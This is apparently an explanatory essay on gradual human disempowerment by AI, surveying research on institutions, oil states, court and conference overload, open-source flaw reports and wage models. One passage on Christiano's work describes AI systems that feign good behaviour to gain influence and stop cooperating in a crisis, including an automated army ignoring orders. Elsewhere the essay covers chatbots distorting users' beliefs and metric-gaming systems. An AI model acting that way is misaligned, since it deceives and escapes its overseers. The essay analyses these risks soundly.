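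Human culture might lose influence over society without visibly declining. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the present situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their communities have little influence over the states they live in. People in general could similarly produce more music and fiction while having less say over what the wider society believes.

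### Can votes, laws and culture correct one another?

Societies have ways of repairing this sort of damage. Voters can tax AI companies and share out the money, courts can enforce rights against governments, and the public can shame a company into changing course. Gradual disempowerment would happen only if all of these failed.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links between systems can spread harm as easily as they correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence legislators and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If a state taxes AI firms and supports its unemployed citizens, it protects their incomes, but they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what citizens hear. More direct democracy would restrain the state,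 but it would leave policy more exposed to AI's effects on public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues' most important reply is that the checks share a cause of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that votes, courts and public opinion each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together less than 1% of the time. If one underlying change can disable them all, the figure could be as high as 20%. Kulveit and colleagues think there is such a change, because all three systems would stop needing people at about the same time.

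This is a good reason to expect the failures to be correlated, but it doesn't show how strongly. Tobacco companies eventually lost to doctors, courts and legislatures, though a fair reply is that all the doctors, judges and legislators were human. The power of votes may also depend less on work than the argument implies. Retired people produce little that governments can tax, yet rich democracies pay them pensions because they vote, the law entitles them to the money and younger people expect to grow old. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would last if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position and there were no majority of workers to support them.

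Other critics question whether humans would lose control at all. Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that people will control every AI because they will own it, and replies that many owners will let their AIs act alone to stay competitive. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists further doubts. One is that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, they will have very capable AI advisers to help them with this one. Another is that some futures in which humans hold little power might still be good. Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

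### Christiano's slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano told a similar story in *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. For example, it is easier to measure whether a police force has reduced reported crime than whether it has prevented crime, and whether an adviser has persuaded a voter than whether he has helped her work out what is true. Trial and error works far better on goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue those goals and how well they can pursue the ones that matter.

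Christiano describes a gradual failure he calls "going out with a whimper", in which the measures serve people well at first. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might begin by answering calls faster, then find that hiding its failures and intimidating complainants reduces complaints more easily. People notice some of these abuses and improve the measure, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without automation that has the same fault. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a while they really are getting richer. A state that slows down also falls behind its rivals.

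In Christiano's second story, training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so gains them influence. The breakdown comes during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Some automated systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because human institutions can no longer restrain them. He also describes a quieter version, in which an automated army doesn't respond to a general's order.

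Christiano's two stories describe what may happen if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues think that solving it would not be enough. In their examples, the tax office, army and newspaper could each have a perfectly obedient AI and still gradually stop serving the public. Their argument is therefore more ambitious, and it relies more on competition and institutions' reduced dependence on people, which are harder to study than a faulty training method.

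### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about incentives. They say that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. For example, Silicon Valley firms have offered free meals and laundry because skilled programmers could work elsewhere. If AI does the programming, the firms no longer need to attract programmers. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when powerful actors lose their reasons to invest in people.

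Parents will probably always prefer human teachers for their children, but that preference is not enough to protect teaching from automation, because somebody has to pay the teachers. If educated workers no longer raise the state's revenue and parents no longer earn wages, wanting human teachers will not keep schools open.

Drago and Laine differ from Kulveit and colleagues about who gains. In the intelligence curse, a small group of people who own or tax the AI systems probably stays in charge, at least for a while. In gradual disempowerment, even those people may end up approving decisions they don't understand. An unemployed family might not notice the difference, but it affects which remedies could work. Breaking up a monopoly could help against a small group of owners but do little about competition that no owner controls.

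### What oil states show

Both papers compare a future AI-funded government to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. A state can earn oil revenue without an educated population, so a ruler who controls that revenue can pay the army and a few allies and neglect everyone else. Economists and political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the poor results that often follow, though they disagree about how widely it applies.

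Oil income doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. If they are right, a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide hospitals and schools, as long as it fears that they will revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have that fear, and they add that a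 ruler can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed.

Norway and Venezuela had different institutions when the oil money arrived. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a press that scrutinized them. It put its oil income into a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. Venezuela became a major oil exporter in the 1920s under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez. It later had about four decades of elected government while living on oil, so oil did not make democracy impossible there. But its courts and legislature did little to restrain Hugo Chávez once he controlled the oil money.

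Masi and Ricciuti (2019) tested the pattern more systematically in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They compared how democratic each of 12 countries became after an oil shock with how democratic a weighted mix of previously similar countries became without one. In most cases oil made the country less democratic in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic. The sample is small, and few of the world's oil producers were strong democracies to begin with.

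### Would strong institutions hold against AI?

If money were the only issue, this evidence would be fairly reassuring for established democracies. They could tax AI companies as Norway taxes oil, although how much revenue they could raise is a separate question. Weaker democracies would have more to fear, and Drago and Laine point out that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

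But Norway still depends on its citizens despite its oil wealth. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, and people pay much of the rest, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Even the worst-run oil states need guards, clerks and drilling crews. Oil can replace taxes, but no country has yet had a windfall that could also replace its officials and soldiers, so the evidence from oil states covers only one of the dependencies that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Norway's institutions were also strong partly because of its people, including civil servants who could refuse a bribe and journalists who could report one. A government that automated its ministries might lose some of these safeguards even if its constitution stayed the same.

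Oil also differs from AI in that it runs out. In a sample of 36 producing countries, democracy scores rose by about nine percentage points relative to trend in the fifteen years after oil production began to decline. That supports the idea that governments become more responsive when they need their citizens again. But AI would probably keep improving, and governments might never have to return to taxing work.

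### Harari on finance and law that nobody understands

People might also lose influence because they no longer understand the systems that govern them. In October 2026 Business Today reported an interview in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari called this danger "collective dementia". He argued that humans dominate the planet because they built banks, courts and governments that let millions of strangers cooperate. But he said office work is unnatural for a species that evolved in forests, while AI systems are "bureaucratic natives" that can keep track of every transaction in a bank. Harari expects that within 10 or 20 years they will create financial and legal systems that people can't follow. He thinks humans will then be in a similar position to a cow, which can recognise a farmer but doesn't know that a bond market affects its life.

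Most people already don't understand how a bank clears a payment. They rely on regulators, auditors and judges who do, or who can find out. Harari's worry becomes serious if those experts can no longer understand these systems either, because a court cannot strike down a contract that no judge can interpret. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same possibility for laws written mainly for machines to read. AI could also help by explaining contracts to people who can't afford a lawyer, though they would have to trust the explanation. Harari is less convincing on the details. He agreed with Elon Musk that money might disappear within a decade, and when the interviewer asked how people would buy bread, he said nobody knows.

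### What chatbot conversations show

Almost everything in this debate is argument, so data would be valuable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

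The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of those given by human judges. No researcher read users' conversations without permission, and the system produced summaries of common patterns instead.

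Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

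These figures measure potential harm. The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent their partner a message that Claude drafted. They found apparent distortion of users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of their actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them.

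In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowering potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

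Sharma and colleagues say very little about institutions. They define disempowerment by whether someone sees their situation accurately and acts on their own values, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. A citizen who understood politics perfectly and voted sincerely would also count as fully empowered, even if they had no effect on the government, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people on those teams have stopped using their own judgement, important work will reflect human values less. That is plausible, but they did not study workplaces or governments.

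The study does support one smaller part of the argument, because people gave up their judgement voluntarily and were often pleased with the result. Gradual disempowerment depends on managers and ministers doing the same. Better evidence would come from measuring institutions themselves, for example what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, or whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. Duvenaud says that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

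### Duvenaud's estimate

In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, which could include people surviving as poor-quality uploads that nobody ever runs. The estimate covers both sudden and gradual causes, and when Wiblin asked him to divide it between them, he gave only the total. He thinks the most likely future is one in which society goes some way towards gradual disempowerment, and then AI alignment fails or a faster takeover follows.

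Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in history, economics and sociology, and he did not derive his estimate from a model. He reasons that every species has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and that humans would need an outcome no other group of beings has achieved. When Wiblin asked what the estimate would be if a competitive world full of non-human minds counted as a good outcome, Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, mostly for the risk of a singleton with the wrong values. Someone who accepted all his predictions about human institutions, but thought better of the minds that might replace people, could therefore reach an estimate about a tenth as large.

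## Can AI overwhelm institutions with speed and volume?

Besides making institutions less responsive, AI could make them break down, simply by sending them more work than they can handle.

Many institutions have long relied on the effort it takes to use them. Suing somebody meant paying a lawyer or spending weeks learning procedure. Proving a theorem took months, and finding a security flaw in a widely used program took an expert. This effort limited how many lawsuits, papers and bug reports institutions had to review. It was also a rough test of seriousness, since few people would go through it for a claim they didn't care about or a paper they didn't understand. The test was never fair, because it also kept out people with good claims and no money. AI now does much of the work of preparing a submission, but somebody still has to judge it, and judging has not become easier at the same rate.

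The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld ran into this problem early. In February 2023 it received about five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped taking them (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). A magazine can pause submissions or hire more readers, but a US federal court can't refuse to hear cases wholesale, and only Congress can increase the number of judges.

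### How a backlog grows

Suppose a benefits office receives 100 cases a week and can decide 110, so it has no backlog. (All figures here are invented.) Then claimants start using AI, and filings double to 200 a week. The backlog grows by 90 cases a week and reaches 4,680 after a year. If the office takes cases in order, someone who files at that point will wait more than 42 weeks.

The office now buys AI of its own and doubles its capacity to 220. That puts it only 20 cases a week ahead of new filings, so clearing the backlog takes another 234 weeks, or four and a half years. If the office receives *a* cases a week, could originally decide *c*, and gets a new capacity of *c′* after *t* weeks, then

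weeks to clear the backlog = (a − c) × t / (c′ − a)

The formula shows why the timing of the new capacity matters so much.

| New capacity arrives after | New weekly capacity | Backlog by then | Weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 220 | 4,680 | 234 |
| 52 weeks | 290 | 4,680 | 52 |
| 13 weeks | 220 | 1,170 | 58.5 |

The example assumes that every new filing takes as long to decide as an old one. If clerks could decide each of the additional 100 filings in a tenth of the usual time, the office would only just keep up. The example also assumes that the wait doesn't deter anyone from filing. Some claimants would probably hear about it and not file, which would shorten the queue but leave them without a decision. The economist Samuel Hammond has based a scenario on agencies overloaded in this way. A backlog in one office can spread to others that depend on its decisions.

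### More people suing without a lawyer

The best measurements of overload come from the US federal courts. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases not filed by prisoners. For about two decades, people representing themselves (pro se litigants) appeared in around 11% of cases. That share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than from defendants.

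AI is probably a large part of the explanation. The increase was concentrated in cases that depend on a well-organised written account, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes, while self-representation barely rose in complex fields such as patents. Pro se filings also passed their previous peak in all but six states, which rules out most local causes. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, but 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone gained access to it at once, leaving no comparison group. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would fit all these patterns.

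Some types of cases grew especially fast. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a law firm's finding that employment suits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in a year.

The courts did not slow down by the simplest measure, the share of pro se cases finished within 180 days, which stayed within its pre-pandemic range. Because many more cases were coming in, the courts were closing over 4,000 a quarter within that time, up from about 2,000. Outcomes hardly changed either. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%. Shah and Levy found little sign that easier filing had brought in much weaker cases.

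The courts became more useful to some plaintiffs, as settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. *The New Pro Se* (2026) adds that complaints containing AI-generated text come more often from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants with chatbots can't explain the surge. But the surge doesn't closely match the poorer groups reformers most want to help.

Individual cases are generating more work. Courts record each motion, response, order and hearing as a docket entry, and most entries take someone's time. Shah and Levy found that pro se cases generated 23.3 entries in their first 180 days by the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9 before AI. Cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5, presumably because lawyers use AI too. With more pro se cases and more entries in each, total pro se entries per court were 158% above their earlier average.

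So the federal courts absorbed the extra work without failing or measurably slowing. One reason is that self-represented cases were a small part of the total, so civil filings overall were only about 14% above their earlier average. (In the invented benefits office, even a 14% rise would add four cases a week to the backlog.) But the figures on speed don't show whether judges gave each case less attention, which might let an overloaded court keep pace for a while. Shah and Levy expect a larger surge in state and local courts, which handle more than 90% of civil cases and usually charge lower fees, but they have not yet measured it.

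### A conference that changed its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2027 committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and possibly many more if it did nothing. Submissions had already risen by 50% at one related conference and 66% at another. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years.

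Besides volume, the committee worried that AI had made it much easier to produce a paper that solves an important problem without its authors understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such a paper might be correct, but researchers go to a conference partly to question one another, and they learn little from a speaker who can't answer basic questions.

The committee therefore changed the rules for 2027. Nobody may appear on more than five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, make the papers public, and say how they used AI. Under STOC's call for papers, they must also make a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work and how it differs from earlier research. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

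The video requirement partly replaces the effort that AI removed. Making a video takes little time for someone who understands the paper, but it is awkward for someone who doesn't. Reviewers don't have to watch the whole video, since the committee expects them to use it mainly when they suspect that the authors can't explain their own result. A longer paper would also have taken the authors more effort, but reviewers would have had to read it.

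Even with these rules, the public list of STOC 2027 submissions shows 1,665 papers, twice as many as before. That is about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members. A limit on submissions per author doesn't stop new authors from adding to the total. STOC adapted before the deadline rather than after a crisis, but nobody can judge the result until the committee announces its decisions in February 2027.

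Other research bodies are also putting the burden back on authors. Maruccia (2026) reports on TechSpot that arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, will ban authors for a year if they post a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. To return, they will have to get a paper through peer review elsewhere.

### More software flaws than fixes

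Open-source maintainers, who look after freely available computer code and are often volunteers, have had a harder time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to search important software for security flaws before attackers find them.

Glasswing had 37,966 findings by 2 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), which reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger, and 5,276 of those were genuine flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws and had received reports of another 4,866 that the ledger did not mark as fixed. Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193 to maintainers.

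Garrity counted only 15 new fixes since September. At that pace, the maintainers would need about half a century to work through the reports they already had, though this estimate is probably far too pessimistic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches as of 30 November, nearly three times the figure four weeks earlier. Maintainers may have sped up, or the ledger may have been out of date, but most of the flaws were still unpatched.

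Checking the findings also takes human time. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to see everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. The error rate evidently varies widely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and six independent research firms had confirmed more than 90% of the 1,752 serious findings they checked.

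If a maintainer ignores a report of a real flaw, attackers can still find the flaw. Courts and conferences don't have this problem. A judge who dismisses a lawsuit, for example, is usually finished with it. However, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and identifies only two that anyone has exploited so far.

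Anthropic has responded partly by giving maintainers less time. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The company's reasoning is sound, since a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It also promises to include a patch or workaround where possible. But a shorter deadline doesn't increase the number of hours volunteers can spend on the code.

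Open-source maintenance is the clearest case of an institution falling behind. It has slowed but not failed, since maintainers are still fixing flaws and most of the software still works. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether open-source projects can respond. That seems right, and the same could be said of giving people tools to sue without giving the courts more staff.

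### Can AI help institutions keep up?

Institutions can use AI too, and some software companies already use it to find and fix flaws in their code. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These companies have paid engineers and full control of their own code, while an unpaid maintainer may have neither the time nor the money to build a similar process. Anthropic, which makes the AI, has partnered with a project that helps maintainers sort through reports, but even Anthropic ran short of people to check the AI's output.

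Courts have hardly tested the idea. Shah and Levy note that interim guidance prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest that the judiciary could relax this rule or send simple cases to magistrate judges. A more drastic option would be a new lower court that handled the simplest cases mostly with AI. Any of these could shorten a queue, but both sides in a lawsuit could use up the extra capacity by filing more motions. Federal agencies are in a particularly difficult position because AI has made it cheaper to sue them but not cheaper for them to respond.

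At STOC, reviewers may use AI to check whether a proof is correct and whether someone has proved the result before. For its 2026 edition, STOC had already offered authors an optional review from an AI tool built on Google's Gemini model. This approach should suit mathematics better than most fields, since software can check a formal proof line by line. The committee would still have to use its own judgment to decide which of several hundred correct papers deserve a place.

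The capacity argument is therefore partly right. AI adds the most capacity where somebody can easily check its work and has the authority and money to act on it. A company patching its own product meets those conditions. Deciding whether an employer discriminated against someone fits them much less well, because checking the decision means reviewing the evidence again.

The other way to keep up is to make submitting harder, which works well for a conference. In a court, it would bring back the barrier that kept out people with good claims. A $2,000 filing fee would probably end the surge in self-represented lawsuits within a month, but it would also undo most of the benefit of letting those people file.

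### Hartzog and Silbey's different argument

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, published in the *UC Law Journal*, that AI wears down institutions even when people use it exactly as its designers intended. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law, medicine or journalism more than any particular court or hospital. Their argument has little to do with volume. If they are right, a court could use AI to decide every case on time and still be in decline.

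Their first concern is that AI erodes expertise. AI systems seem more accurate and reliable than they are, so people hand over skilled tasks, lose the skill, and then spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes. For example, a young lawyer who has never searched through old cases may not notice when an AI has invented one.

Hartzog and Silbey also think automation damages the way institutions make decisions. An official who objects to a cruel rule may start an argument that leads to a better one, but when software applies the rule in a second, no one has a chance to start that argument. They believe institutions adapt through this sort of reflection and conflict, and become rigid without it.

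The remaining harm is to relationships between people. Colleagues who ask a chatbot instead of each other have fewer chances to build trust or practise disagreeing in good faith. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that bringing AI into an institution immediately gives it "a half-life", and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires Hartzog and Silbey's essay but wants a narrower title. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the essay's criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible approach to AI. But Hartzog and Silbey explicitly include facial recognition and automated content moderation, so they mean more than chatbots.

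Each of these mechanisms is believable, and the worry about lost skill is the most convincing, since it only requires people to get out of practice. The argument that this damage would destroy institutions is much weaker. A half-life implies a rate of decay, which Hartzog and Silbey don't estimate. Falling trust in institutions wouldn't prove the argument either, because, as a reviewer for Jotwell points out, polls have shown trust falling year after year. Hartzog and Silbey also say little about people whom institutions served badly before AI. Someone who could never afford a lawyer, and who has just used a chatbot to win a settlement from a landlord, may not feel that the rule of law is dying.

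STOC's rules suggest that institutions can allow AI and still require human understanding. Authors may use AI as much as they like, but a person has to explain the result. Hartzog and Silbey's argument allows for this sort of remedy, since they predict social dissolution only if no rules limit AI's spread. A useful test would be to switch off the AI for a week in an office that had used it for several years, and see whether the staff could still do the work and give reasons for their decisions.

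Their argument matters most for institutions that are already overloaded. With 4,680 cases waiting, the head of the benefits office has a strong reason to let software make the decisions and very little time to train new staff. This might clear the queue, but the staff might also lose the ability to tell a claimant why the software turned her down.

### Policy myopia

Governments also have limited attention. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines a future in which AI systems choose what officials and the public see, and favour whatever causes the strongest reaction. Governments then respond to visible crises and neglect larger, slower problems. A health ministry might spend its whole budget on the outbreak in the news and let its disease-monitoring laboratories run down. Humans would gradually lose power as prevention experts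 left, officials delegated more decisions to AI, and the values built into those systems became outdated but hard to change.

This is a hypothetical scenario, which Sahoo supports with a simulation. The simulation assumes that human capacity to challenge AI decisions shrinks by up to 8% a year because of delegation and another 9% when nobody uses it. Under those assumptions, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. But the basic equation has no term for growth in capacity, so the decline is built into the model.

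Sahoo also cites historical evidence, a 39% fall in US federal spending on prevention between 2007 and 2024. Sahoo puts prevention spending in 2007 at $150 billion and says this was about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the whole federal budget was about $2.7 trillion. Sahoo's warning signs are more useful because researchers could start measuring them now. They include how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs.

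## Could the economy grow while wages and public revenue fail?

An overloaded court or benefits office can recover if its government pays for more staff. Governments raise much of that money by taxing what people earn from work, so if AI did the work, the economy might grow while households and the government became poorer. Economic models show how wages could fall in a growing economy. Whether tax revenue would fall too depends on how well governments tax the owners of the AI systems.

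### How output can rise while wages fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. That threshold rises exponentially as computing improves.

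Automation raises wages at first in this model, because the tasks complement one another. If software does a law firm's research, its lawyers can see more clients, and each hour they spend with a client brings in more. But automation also crowds people into fewer kinds of work, which pushes wages down. The balance depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and computers) the economy has. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital and L the supply of labour, people earn more than equivalent machines as long as

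K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

When this no longer holds, there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone. Some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine would cost.

The table shows results from Korinek and Suh's formula for an invented economy with ten units of capital and one of labour. In this economy, tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

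| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As automation rises from 70% to 100%, output grows by about half while the wage falls by almost four-fifths. Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that automation greatly increases pay.

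Investment can delay or prevent the fall in wages, because new capital makes human work scarce again. If the stock of capital doubled while automation went from 70% to 80%, the wage would rise from 4.7 to 7.7 instead of dropping to 3.7. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Under their assumptions about saving and productivity, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages grow fastest when that share is 9%.

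That result assumes that some tasks always remain for humans. If there is no limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines will never be able to do them all, and wages may rise forever. But if the human brain sets a limit, machines will eventually reach it, and wages will collapse however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for automation. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2% and wages keep pace, much as they have for the past century. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI automates a large share of work very quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse and only start to recover around the ninth year, once investment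 has caught up, and few families could live on their savings for that long.

According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the differences between these versions come from how complex human tasks are for machines and how fast AI improves. Korinek and Suh find that if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even when some tasks always remain for people. If a society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything.

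This early model leaves out most of what makes a wage collapse frightening. A single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages fall. Everyone who wants a job has one, and all output is sold. Later work has dropped some of these simplifications. Trammell's warning about extreme inequality accounts for who owns the capital. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that people would become less capable as AI spread, whereas Korinek and Suh hold human ability fixed. In 2026, an investment newsletter challenged the assumption that all output is sold.

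### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic disaster. The firm published it in February and called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it had helped cause that week's dip in the stock market.

The trouble begins with business software. By mid-2026, AI coding tools are so good that a company can threaten to build its own program instead of renewing a $500,000 contract, so software firms have to cut their prices. Their customers also need fewer licences because they are laying off staff. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees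 and $20 million on AI. Its costs fall by 14%, while its spending on AI quadruples. Other companies with many office workers do the same.

US job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026. By early 2027, AI agents are shopping on people's behalf. They find the cheapest insurance, flights and deliveries and avoid card fees, which ruins firms that relied on customers not shopping around. Professionals who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her lowers the pay of existing drivers. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so even fairly few layoffs among them do great damage. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new unemployment claims reach 487,000 in the third.

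Then the losses spread to finance. Software companies default on loans from private lenders, including a $5 billion loan to the customer-service firm Zendesk. Life insurers turn out to hold a lot of this debt, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. People with excellent credit records are struggling with mortgages that looked safe when they took them out. Labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Federal revenue in early 2028 is 12% below official projections, and politicians are still arguing over payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing.

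### Who would buy the output?

Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. The argument is that if machines replace workers, demand for things like holidays and restaurant meals disappears, because machines don't buy them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied to Citrini by arguing that when a company saves money on wages, the savings become profits, and somebody spends, invests or pays tax on those profits. For total demand to collapse as Citrini describes, the owners of capital would have to leave their money idle. Flight is right about the accounting. Even in Citrini's story, technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which is income for whoever builds them.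 But that income goes to different people from those who lost their wages, so total spending could hold up while thousands of former office workers defaulted on their mortgages.

Flight also argues that AI would make goods cheaper, so people could buy more with what they earned. But lower prices would not reduce existing debts. If a family's income and all prices fall by 20%, the family can still afford the same food, but a fixed mortgage payment that took 30% of its income now takes 37.5%. This makes Citrini's concern about mortgages more convincing than its claim that nobody would buy the output.

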